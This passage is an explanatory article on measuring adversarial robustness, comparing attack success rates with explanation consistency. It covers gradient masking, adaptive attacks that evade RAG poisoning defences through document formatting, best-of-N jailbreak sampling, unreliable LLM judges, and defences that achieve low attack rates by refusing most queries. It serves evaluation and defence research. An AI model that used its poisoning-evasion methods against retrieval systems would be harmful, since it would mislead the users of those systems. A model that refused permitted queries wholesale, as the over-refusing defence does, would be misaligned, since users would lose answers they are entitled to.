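# Attack success rate and explanation consistency as tests of adversarial robustness claims

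## What do attack success rate and explanation consistency measure?

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered or written to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong or forbidden output. The attacker might add faint noise to a photograph so that an image classifier misreads it, pad the address of a phishing page so that a filter lets it through, or word a request so that a chatbot answers something its developer trained it to refuse (a "jailbreak"). Researchers have proposed many defences, and they mostly judge them by comparing the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that work, with and without the defence. *ROBY* (2020), which estimates a classifier's robustness from the shape of its decision boundaries, treats ASR as the "gold standard" and checks its own scores against it.

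Attack success rate shows how often attacks made the output wrong, but not why the output stayed correct in the other cases. Some researchers therefore also look at explanations, which give each part of an input a share of the credit for the output. Explanation consistency is the similarity between the explanations for a clean input and its attacked version. If a model relies on the same parts of the input under attack as before, its explanations should stay roughly the same.

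Attack success rate (ASR) and explanation consistency can give conflicting evidence about robustness. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) tested phishing and network-intrusion detectors and point out that a model can keep its label while its explanation reorders completely, and that a stable explanation does not guarantee a stable label. This raises the question of what to conclude when a defence lowers ASR but explanations remain unstable, or when explanations stabilise but attacks still succeed.

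### Counting attacks

A success rate means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, may change and may try. Rajhans and Khawarev let the attacker shift each feature of a record by at most a budget $\varepsilon$. This limit is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the list of changes and the norm is the size of the largest one. They first rescale each feature to a standard deviation of 1, so their largest budget, 0.3, allows each feature to shift by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

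The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker can compute the model's gradients, the rates at which its loss changes with each feature, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. There may also be features the attacker can't change. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) considers credit scoring, where an applicant can misreport income but can't change a date of birth.

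The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $y$ is the true label, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The attack changes every feature by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss.

For classifiers, researchers often report robust accuracy instead of ASR. Robust accuracy is the share of samples that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The two measures are closely related, but the exact relation depends on the denominator of ASR. Suppose the model classifies $c$ of $n$ test samples correctly before any attack. The attack flips $s$ of those $c$ to a wrong answer, and samples that were already wrong stay wrong. Then clean accuracy is $c/n$ and robust accuracy is $(c-s)/n$.

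If the denominator is all $n$ samples and any wrong answer under attack counts as a success, then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = 1 - \text{robust accuracy},$$

which charges the model's ordinary mistakes to the attacker. If the denominator is only the $c$ samples that the model first got right, then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{correct}} = \frac{s}{c} = 1 - \frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

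This is more than bookkeeping. Suppose an undefended model gets 900 of 1,000 samples right and an attack flips 450 of them. Robust accuracy is 45% and $\text{ASR}_{\text{correct}}$ is 50%. A defended version gets 800 right, and the attack flips 360. Now $\text{ASR}_{\text{correct}}$ is 45%, an apparent improvement, yet robust accuracy has slipped to 44% and $\text{ASR}_{\text{all}}$ has risen from 55% to 56%. The defence has lowered one success rate and raised the other, on the same data. (Both formulas also assume that any wrong answer will do. An attacker who needs one particular wrong label will succeed less often, and robust accuracy alone does not give that rate.)

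Robust accuracy depends on the budget as well, so a single figure describes a single point on a curve. *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026) averages over the curve with a Robustness Index:

$$RI = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \text{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

$\text{Acc}(\varepsilon)$ is accuracy under attack at budget $\varepsilon$. The index runs from 0 to 1, and two values are comparable only when they use the same $\varepsilon_{\max}$.

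For language models, ASR also depends on how many times each prompt is tried and how many of those attempts must succeed, because the same prompt can work on one attempt and fail on the next. According to *The Great Pretender* (2026), the standard jailbreak evaluation sends each prompt once and judges the response once, so a prompt that works one time in ten can score the same as a prompt that works every time. The paper proposes counting a prompt only if it succeeds consistently over $k$ trials, with the usual ASR as the case $k = 1$. If a prompt works half the time and attempts are independent, its expected success rate is 50% with one attempt. With three attempts, the rate is 87.5% if any success counts and 12.5% if all three must succeed.

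All these figures describe only the attacks that somebody ran. A low ASR may reflect a weak attack. It may also reflect gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attack but successful adversarial inputs still exist.

### Giving credit to features

Most of this research uses feature attribution as its form of explanation. For an input with $d$ features, feature attribution returns $d$ scores, one for each feature's contribution to one output. Three methods are common.

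Gradient saliency is the plainest. The score of feature $i$ is the slope of the model's output in that direction,

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

often with the sign dropped. For an image this yields a map of the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. The slope is purely local: it describes what a tiny nudge would do and has nothing to say about how much the feature's present value contributes.

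LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no gradients. It makes many variants of the input by switching features off or altering them, queries the model on each one, and gives more weight to variants close to the original. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted outputs and uses the coefficients as the attributions. The attributions depend on the definition of "close", and because the variants are random, two runs on the same input can give different attributions.

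SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, give the formula:

$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(x_S)\big]$$

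$N$ is the set of all features, and $x_S$ is the input with only the features in $S$ present and the rest set to a baseline value. The bracket is the change in output from adding feature $i$ to $S$. The fraction averages that change over every order in which the features could be added. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, which is not generally true of saliency scores. An exact calculation needs $2^{|N|}$ evaluations of the model, so most users rely on approximations, or on shortcuts for special cases such as decision trees.

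Attribution methods differ in what they substitute for an absent feature. Zero, the population average and a random draw from the training data are all in use, and they give different answers. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind. Even within SHAP, one can replace the absent features independently of the remaining ones or draw them from the values that usually accompany those features, and the two versions agree only if the features are statistically independent. Sarpong and Commey also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, even without an attack. A consistency score therefore depends on the explainer as well as the model, and Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that their own score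 "inherits explainer noise".

### Comparing two explanations

Researchers use conflicting terms for explanation consistency. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on the evaluation of explanations, uses "continuity" for similar explanations of similar inputs and "consistency" for repeated runs on an identical input. Others use "stability" or "robustness" for much the same thing. Whatever the name, the calculation reduces two attribution vectors, $s$ for the clean input and $s'$ for the attacked one, to a number.

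Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(s,s') = \frac{\langle s, s'\rangle}{\|s\|\,\|s'\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two attribution vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores overall size, so comparing a vector with a copy in which every attribution is halved still gives 1. A few large scores also tend to dominate the result. *Agree to Disagree* (2021), which compares explanations across retrained copies of a model, rejects cosine similarity because it misses small but important changes. The same problem seems to apply to attacked inputs.

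Rank correlation compares the order of the features. In Spearman's version, with no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{j}\big(\text{rank}(s_j) - \text{rank}(s'_j)\big)^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

This discards the magnitudes. Swapping two adjacent features changes the score as much at the bottom of the list as at the top, and in an image with thousands of nearly irrelevant pixels, the order at the bottom is mostly noise.

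Top-$k$ overlap deals with that problem by comparing only the highest-ranked features. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) uses a version called Precision@k, the fraction of the $k$ most important features that the two explanations share. It ignores lower-ranked features, the order within the top $k$, and the size of the scores. It can also change abruptly when two features with nearly equal scores fall on either side of the cutoff, so the choice of $k$ matters.

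Mean absolute drift keeps the magnitudes:

$$D = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} |s'_i - s_i|$$

Attribution drift is the general term for the size of such a change. The average hides where the change happened, because one large change among 80 features can produce the same average as many small ones. Drift is also measured in the units of the model's output, so comparing raw values between models can be meaningless. Rajhans and Khawarev warn that their SHAP values for XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, are in log-odds, while those for random forests are in probabilities.

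Explanation consistency also depends on which samples are averaged. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review, defines explanation robustness only for cases where the model's output stays similar, which restricts the measure to attacks that failed or nearly failed. An average over all samples includes successful attacks too, and explanations tend to change more when the prediction flips, as *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) points out. Part of this larger change can be purely a matter of convention. In a two-class model with a single log-odds score, the explanation of "why negative" is the explanation of "why positive" with every sign reversed, so software that always explains the predicted class would report a cosine similarity near −1 even for an input that had barely crossed the decision boundary.

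Explanation consistency also depends on what the attack targets. Rajhans and Khawarev attack the label and then recompute the explanation. *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) measures explanation robustness by attacking the explanation itself. The attacker tries to make one image's explanation resemble another's, and the score is the distance that remains between them. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) warns of attacks that completely decouple an explanation from the prediction, in which case the explanation is no longer evidence about the model.

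There is no agreed threshold for "consistent" either. Sakib and colleagues compare explanations for different inputs that share a label, instead of explanations for clean and attacked versions of one input. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The average cosine similarity between explanations was about 0.11 on test data, and it fell to about 0.09 after they swapped some words for synonyms. A value of 0.11 would look very low for two versions of the same photograph, but here it was the baseline for unaltered reviews.

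### A linear example

An explanation can change while the model's way of computing its output stays fixed, as an example with two features shows. Let the score be $2a + b$, and let the model answer "positive" whenever the score exceeds 1. The clean input is $(1, 1)$, with a score of 3. With a baseline of zero, SHAP averages the change in score from adding $a$ to an empty input and the change from adding $a$ when $b$ is already present. Both changes are 2, so the attribution of $a$ is 2. By the same reasoning, the attribution of $b$ is 1. For any linear model, a feature's attribution is its weight times its difference from the baseline.

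With a budget of 0.6 per feature, an attacker can lower the score only to 1.2, at the input $(0.4, 0.4)$. The score is still positive, so no attack within this budget can succeed on this sample. But the attacker can also move the input to $(0.4, 1.6)$, where the attributions become $(0.8, 1.6)$ and feature $b$ now has a larger attribution than feature $a$.

With a budget of 0.7, by contrast, the fast gradient sign method pushes both features down to 0.3, the score drops to 0.9, and the answer flips. The attributions are now $(0.6, 0.3)$, in the same proportion as before.

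| | Clean input | Failed attack | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input $(a, b)$ | (1, 1) | (0.4, 1.6) | (0.3, 0.3) |
| Score | 3 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Answer | positive | positive | negative |
| SHAP attributions of the score, baseline zero | (2, 1) | (0.8, 1.6) | (0.6, 0.3) |
| Cosine similarity to clean | – | 0.8 | 1 |
| Rank correlation with clean | – | −1 | 1 |
| Top-1 overlap with clean | – | 0 | 1 |
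| Mean absolute drift | – | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| Gradient saliency | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

In the one case where the attack worked, the explanation is perfectly consistent by three of the four measures. In the case where no attack could have worked, the same measures range from a mild 0.8 to total reversal. Gradient saliency doesn't change in either case, because a linear model has the same slopes everywhere.

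The baseline matters just as much. Moving the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(-1,-1)$ changes the clean attributions to $(4, 2)$ and those for the failed attack to $(2.8, 2.6)$. Feature $a$ now ranks first in both, so whether the most important feature changes depends partly on a setting in the explainer. The cosine similarity rises to 0.96, but mean absolute drift is still 0.9 because the baseline cancels when one attribution is subtracted from the other.

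The weights stayed at 2 and 1 and the threshold at 1 throughout. Those numbers are the model's mechanism, the features and internal computations on which its output depends. SHAP correctly moved $b$ up the ranking, because $b$ supplied more of the score at $(0.4, 1.6)$. The new ranking does not mean that the model switched to a different rule.

In a neural network or a tree ensemble the rule can effectively differ from one input to the next, and there attribution drift may mix two things. Consider any attribution of the form slope times distance from the baseline, $\phi_i = g_i\,(x_i - r_i)$, where $r$ is the baseline. If an attack changes $x_i$ to $x'_i$ and the slope from $g_i$ to $g'_i$, then

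$$\phi'_i - \phi_i = g_i\,(x'_i - x_i) + (g'_i - g_i)(x'_i - r_i).$$

The first term comes from the attacker moving the input, and the second comes from the model responding differently at the new point. In the linear example, the second term is zero, so the first accounts for the whole total. A consistency score is the sum of the two terms.

To separate them, a researcher needs an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one part of an input, a model or a defence to see what depends on it. In the example, one could hold $b$ fixed, change $a$ slightly, and find that the score changes at a rate of 2 both before and after the attack. Attributions do not replace this test. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attributions describe associations relative to a chosen reference and become causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state.

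### No single number for the mismatch

A brief search of preprints found no paper that defines a single statistic for the gap between attack success and explanation consistency, though one may exist. The literature instead reports the two as separate numbers. Rajhans and Khawarev report the Robustness Index alongside an Explainability Stability Index, which they compute from drift alone. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) studies language models that select a passage of text as the reason for their answer, and it reports the change in task performance separately from the quality of the selected passages. Baviskar has a single "Semantic Robustness Index", but it scores only the explanations, using a language model to judge how plausible and stable they are. Dembinsky and colleagues sort the metrics they found into 41 groups, none of which measures this gap, and they see no consensus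 on how to combine even explanation metrics with one another.

Combining the measures into one number may not help. ASR is a proportion of samples or attempts, cosine similarity can be negative, and drift is in whatever units the model uses, so any formula that merged them would need a conversion that nobody has justified. Averages also don't show which samples were affected. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20 inputs out of 100 and disrupts the explanations of 20. If these are the same 20 inputs, every surviving prediction kept its explanation, but if the two groups don't overlap, a quarter of the survivors did not, even though both averages are the same. Rajhans and Khawarev's published figures for tree models don't show which case applies to their detectors, because they computed the two indices on different subsets of the test data.

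## What can lower an attack success rate without making a system more robust?

An attack success rate counts the successes that somebody found, whereas a defender wants to know about all the successes that exist. For classifiers, one common way to write the wanted quantity is the average worst-case loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

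Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distance between the clean input $x$ and the altered input $x'$, and the average runs over the test data. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that evaluators usually cannot compute this maximum exactly, so an attack only searches for it. If the search falls short, the measured ASR is too low. A defence that only hampers the search or changes how the evaluator counts successes will look like an improvement.

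### Masked gradients

Gradient masking is the best-known way to hamper the search. In the previous section, the fast gradient sign method flipped the clean input $(1, 1)$ with a budget of 0.7 on a linear model with score $2a + b$ and threshold 1. If a "defence" rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1 before scoring, the score becomes a step function, which is flat except at the jumps. The gradient at $(1, 1)$ is then zero, so the attack leaves the input unchanged and fails on a sample it used to flip.

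But the input $(0.3, 0.3)$ is still within the budget and still scores 0.9. An attacker can find it by computing gradients as if the rounding step had a slope of 1, or by ignoring gradients and querying the model at different points.

Explanation consistency would not reveal the problem, because the attack returns the clean input unchanged. The SHAP explanations before and after the attack are therefore identical, and the consistency score is perfect. Comparing explanations with and without the defence is more informative. SHAP gives $(2, 1)$ for both models, which suggests that the defence didn't change what the model relies on. Gradient saliency drops from $(2, 1)$ to $(0, 0)$, which is itself a warning sign.

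Masking used to be common in published defences. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *TriShieldRAG* that Athalye and two co-authors examined nine defences from a single conference in 2018. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", a form of masking, and attacks tailored to each defence broke them. Tramèr and colleagues later tested thirteen more defences the same way and got the same result. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) note in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that all thirteen appeared after researchers had written guidelines for evaluation.

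Pintor and colleagues describe six ways a gradient-based attack can fail even though successful adversarial inputs exist. To automate part of the checking for these failures, they give a measurable warning sign for each.

| What goes wrong | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | Pretend that part has a slope of 1 when computing gradients |
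| Randomness or noisy training makes the gradient misleading | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 points very close to the input | Average the loss over many random draws |
| The software returns the last point of the search, even if only an earlier one succeeded | A successful point appears on the search path but not at its end | Keep the best point |
| The search stops too early | In the last 10 steps, the best loss still improved by at least 1% of its total range | Take more steps, or larger ones |
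| The attack targets a copy of the model that lacks part of the defence | The result fools the copy but not the real model | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| The search gets stuck in a flat region | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Use a different loss |

Pintor and colleagues found the third failure in the four most-used Python libraries for such attacks. It affected their versions of projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small gradient steps and moves the input back inside the budget after each one. The fourth affected two published defences, whose evaluations ran only 7 and 10 steps. The last check is perhaps the most useful when reading someone else's paper. With no limit on the budget, the attacker could replace the input with a sample from another class, so an attack that still fails must be broken.

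The first two checks come before the attack and use a small random subset of samples, because running the full attack is pointless if the gradients are useless. The other checks come after it. Replacing a bad copy of the model or a bad loss still takes human judgement. If no indicator goes off, that rules out only these known failures.

### Attacks that ignore the defence

An attack that works as intended can also have a low success rate against a system that isn't robust. Existing attacks, with their default settings, are tuned to existing defences, so Carlini and colleagues expect them to do badly against a new one for reasons that have little to do with robustness. They require adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the defence, and consider results against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". The assumption of full knowledge comes from cryptography, where a system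 should stay secure even if everything except the key is public.

Mohanty and colleagues still use this standard in 2026, and their own defence, TriShieldRAG, shows why. It protects retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions using documents retrieved by a search. Anyone who can add documents to the collection can poison it by planting false ones. TriShieldRAG screens each document individually, re-ranks the retrieved documents by a trust score, and has three language models from different companies vote on the answer.

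The evaluation used 100 questions for each of two document collections, with five false documents per question, all taken from an earlier research group's published attack. An attack succeeded if the system gave the attacker's wrong answer. The adaptive attack kept the false text and changed only the documents' formatting to avoid a pattern the first stage checked for.

| Collection | Attack | ASR without defence | ASR with TriShieldRAG |
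|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Non-adaptive | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adaptive | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Non-adaptive | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adaptive | 86% | 85% |

The adaptive attack is the weaker of the two against an undefended system, so an evaluator who chose the attack with the highest baseline ASR would have chosen the wrong one. The defence gave no measurable protection on either dataset. It raised ASR on Natural Questions, and the difference on HotpotQA was within noise.

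Mohanty and colleagues found the reason from their logs of what each stage did for every question. Against the non-adaptive attack, the first stage had done nearly all the blocking, and nearly all of that was due to a single indicator. That indicator gave every false document a score of exactly 0.5, which was also the threshold for blocking. After the formatting change, all 500 documents passed.

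Both later stages then failed because they judged the retrieved documents as a group. The false documents were so similar to one another that the system ranked them as more trustworthy than the true ones. When the three models disagreed, the system discarded the least trusted document, which by then was a true one. Agreement among the models was no safeguard either. In a separate test that fixed the number of false documents, agreement was highest, at 0.96, when all five retrieved documents were false and 99% of attacks succeeded.

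Explaining the defence helped here because it showed which check the result depended on, and therefore which attack to try next. Comparing the model's explanations of its answers before and after the non-adaptive attack would probably have shown nothing wrong, since the first stage had removed the false documents and the model was reading much the same text in both cases.

### Rates that measure different things

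Even with strong attacks, two attack success rates may not be comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and ask whether the two probabilities being compared are of the same kind. They liken a bad comparison to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the old one, a mismatch that a larger sample wouldn't fix.

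They set two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. "Conceptual coherence" requires that comparing the two underlying probabilities makes sense as evidence for the claim. "Measurement validity" requires that each ASR measures the probability it is meant to measure. An evaluator therefore has to state the attacker's knowledge and powers, what counts as success, and which population of harmful requests the test set represents. Both ASRs also have to use the same rule for combining repeated attempts.

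One of their examples is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, with rates of 89% and 31%. The first method drew 392 responses to each request, under 49 different sampling settings, and submitted the most promising one to the judge. The second method got a single response. With 392 tries, a request that works only 1% of the time succeeds at least once with probability

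$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment, drawing 49 responses per request at each setting. The single-response ASR stayed near 20% at almost all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as sampling became more random. More randomness had raised many requests' chance of success from almost zero to a small value, and repeated attempts then produced successes on those requests.

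The same effect could make a defence look better than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. ASR is 20% whether the attacker gets one attempt or fifty. Now suppose every request succeeds a fifth of the time. ASR is still 20% with one attempt, but practically 100% with fifty. Making sampling less random might move a system from the second case towards the first, which would sharply lower the fifty-attempt ASR without changing the single-attempt ASR. Whether to call that robustness depends on how many attempts the threat model allows. But it would be plainly wrong to test the undefended system with fifty attempts and the defended one with a single attempt.

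A useful check is to repeat the unmodified request as many times as the attack is allowed to try. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model fifty times each, with very random sampling, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though that study used a different judge.

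Comparisons of ASR can also mislead when the test set includes harmless requests, because a defence can lower its ASR by refusing them. The same earlier study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in the "political activities" category and found that answering one would clearly break the developer's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless.

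Explanations don't help here, because the fault is in the comparison, not the model. Fixing it requires defining both rates the same way and recomputing them. That is often impossible unless the experimenters logged every attempt, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments.

### Judges that miscount

A program can check whether a classifier's label is right, but somebody has to decide whether a free-text response is harmful. Evaluators mostly leave this to another language model, called the judge. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge flags, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it flags by mistake. For one response per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected reported rate as

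$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, attacks actually succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the judge reports a success rate of 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. These figures imply that its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 30% on the first system, compared with 76% and 16% on the second. If the two systems were the same model before and after a defence, the defence would seem to have cut the attack success rate by 14 percentage points, even though the true rate had not changed.

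Chouldechova and colleagues cite one jailbreak for which two judges ranked the same two Anthropic models in opposite order. A rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64% and 36%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is a large audit of language-model judges against human labels. Its researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. People then rated 6,642 of the outputs that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, on a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers counted ratings of 3 or above as harmful. They then compared the verdicts of four other judges with these labels, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

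The judges did little better than chance. The researchers measured how well the scores from one judge, JailJudge, separated harmful from harmless responses to attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The results ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a different cutoff would not have made JailJudge reliable. Using a panel of judges did not solve the problem either, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

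One judge, used as a filter, had already labelled every response in the sample harmful, so easy cases such as flat refusals were mostly missing. Accuracy over all outputs would presumably be higher. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful responses out of 6,642 as 78%, but those counts give 22%. The filter's precision, the share of responses it labelled harmful that really were, could therefore be either figure, though 22% fits better with the paper's remark that ratings became rarer towards the harmful end.

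The audit corrects a reported ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision. If a judge reports 60% and half of its positive verdicts are right, then

$$0.60 \times 0.50 = 0.30,$$

so only 30% of the attacks are confirmed successes. In one of the paper's comparisons, this correction moved the attack with the highest reported ASR to last place. That attack generates a great many responses and keeps the one that looks most harmful to a judge, which favours the judge's mistakes.

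The 30% leaves out successes that the judge missed. If one in ten unflagged responses was harmful, that adds 4 points and the true rate is 34%. The audit can't measure that fraction because nobody labelled the unflagged responses.

Now suppose the judge missed no successful attacks, and a defence suppresses only the responses the judge had wrongly flagged as successes. The reported ASR falls from 60% to 30%, but the true rate is 30% throughout.

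Precision measured on one system also can't be reused for another, because it depends on the true attack success rate. When half of all attacks succeed, the judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% flags 60% of responses, with a precision of 75%. If a defence cuts the true rate to 10%, the judge flags 36%, and its precision drops to 25% because most of what it flags is now harmless. Applying the old precision would give an estimate of 27%, nearly three times the true rate, which makes the defence look less effective than it is. The proper check is for people to label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged responses, separately for the defended and undefended systems.

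Attributions for the attacked model explain why it produced a response, but not whether the response is harmful. Attributions for the judge could be more useful. If they showed that its verdicts depended on an apologetic tone, for instance, that would be a reason to distrust the judge, but measuring how often it is wrong would still require human labels.

### Refusals that count as a defence

A system that answers nothing has an attack success rate of zero. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis on a question-answering system for UK building rules, shows how much this matters in practice. The system uses LightRAG, which retrieves passages of text and also builds a graph of entities and relations from its documents.

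He planted false documents and counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value, contained none of the required correct values and was not a refusal. The defence had three layers: a retrieval filter that marked down passages from documents missing from an official list, a graph check that removed relations contradicting known values, and a generation check that withheld an answer unless the cited text supported it. He tested all eight on/off combinations of these layers on 72 poisoned questions, three times each, which gave 216 answers per combination. He had decided before the attacks that the defended ASR must be at most half the undefended rate and never above 10%. The undefended rate was 15.7%, so the limit was 7.9%.

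| Layers in use | ASR | Refused | Answered correctly, out of all poisoned queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% |
| Retrieval filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% |
| Generation check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% |
| Retrieval and graph | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% |
| Retrieval and generation | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% |
| Graph and generation | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% |

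Six of the seven defended combinations met the criterion. Two of them kept the planted passages away from the model and roughly doubled the number of correct answers. The other four refused most queries and gave fewer correct answers than the system with no defence. The full defence would rank first on ASR alone, at 0%, although it answered only one in six poisoned queries correctly.

The generation check hadn't detected the false claims either. It always withheld answers because it could not confirm a sentence, never because the evidence contradicted one. It withheld answers about as often on questions that nobody had attacked, and accuracy on those fell from 89.7% to 15.4% when it ran alone.

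Evaluators can easily check whether refusals explain a lower ASR by also reporting the refusal rate, the share of all attacked queries answered correctly, and accuracy on clean questions. Accuracy over answered queries alone is not enough, because it leaves out refused queries, and the full defence scores 82% on it. For jailbreaks, where refusing is usually the right response, evaluators can instead measure how often the system refuses harmless requests. They also have to subtract the requests that the model would have refused without the defence.

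Measuring explanation consistency as well could make the evaluation more misleading when a system refuses queries. If the evaluator drops refusals from the average, the score covers only the few queries that the system answered. If the evaluator keeps them, a system that refuses everything has the same explanation every time and so looks perfectly consistent.

Tracing the sources of an answer was more helpful because it distinguishes keeping the poison out from merely refusing to answer. He found that the share of planted passages cited in the answers was 97% without a defence and zero in every combination with the retrieval filter. The trace was incomplete, however, because the five attacks that still succeeded against the retrieval filter alone cited no planted passage. For two similar cases from a later run, He captured the full text given to the model and found the false claim in the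 descriptions that LightRAG had written for its graph, which no defence layer inspected.

Information from a genuine amendment to the rules also reached the system through the graph descriptions. When he left the amendment off the official list, the filter withheld its passages, but the system still answered 17 of 20 questions about it correctly, compared with 16 when it was listed. He also ran an adaptive attack against each layer, but none targeted the graph descriptions. The retrieval filter's 2.3% attack success rate may therefore be too low for an attacker who knows about them.

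## What do paired results on individual samples reveal?

Averages don't show which samples an attack affected, but evaluators can recover that information if they keep the result for every sample, attack and attempt. This information matters even when they test a single system, because they usually run several attacks and have to combine the results.

### Combining attacks sample by sample

Suppose an evaluator runs three attacks on five images. In the table, 1 means that the classifier got the attacked image wrong.

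| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error rate | 40% | 40% | 20% | 80% |

A common practice is to report the worst single attack, which here gives 40%. But an attacker who can try all three attacks on each image and keep whichever works will break four images out of five. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this "attack bundling" and argues that evaluators should report the bundled rate. If $b_{ia}$ is 1 when attack $a$ breaks sample $i$ and 0 otherwise, then

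$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_a b_{ia} \;\ge\; \max_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_{ia}.$$

The left side is the per-sample worst case, and the right side is the worst single attack. The gap between them can be very large. In Goodfellow's extreme case, each of $n$ attacks breaks only one of $n$ samples, and no two attacks break the same one. Every attack then has an error rate of $1/n$, which is close to zero for large $n$, but the bundled rate is 100%. The gap is smaller with only a few attacks, because the bundled rate can't exceed the sum of the separate rates. For example, two attacks with rates of 30% and 25% give a bundled rate between 30% and 55%.

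Carlini and colleagues recommend the same calculation in their guidelines, though they concede that the worst single attack often comes very close to it in practice. This matches Goodfellow's own demonstration on a classifier of handwritten digits, where adding random noise and an attack that needs less computation to a strong gradient attack made it only slightly stronger. Repeating the attacks from several random starting points helped more. The per-sample figure is still worth computing because it avoids inconclusive comparisons in which each defence does better against a different attack.

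Bundling assumes that the attacker can try several attacks before committing to one. A service might ban an account that keeps probing it, although an attacker with a copy of the model can experiment privately. An attacker who doesn't know the input in advance and has little time may not be able to bundle. If the model's output is partly random, an attack that worked once may fail the next time, so Goodfellow suggests choosing the attack that does best on average over several calls.

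### Two ways to lower the rate by 15 points

The same per-sample records show what a defence changed. Suppose an evaluator attacks 1,000 samples with and without a defence, rerunning the attacks against each version of the system, and ASR falls from 40% to 25%. The defence might have fixed 150 samples and broken none, or fixed 300 and broken 150 others.

| Without the defence | With the defence | Fixes only | Fixes and new failures |
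|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | Broken | 250 | 100 |
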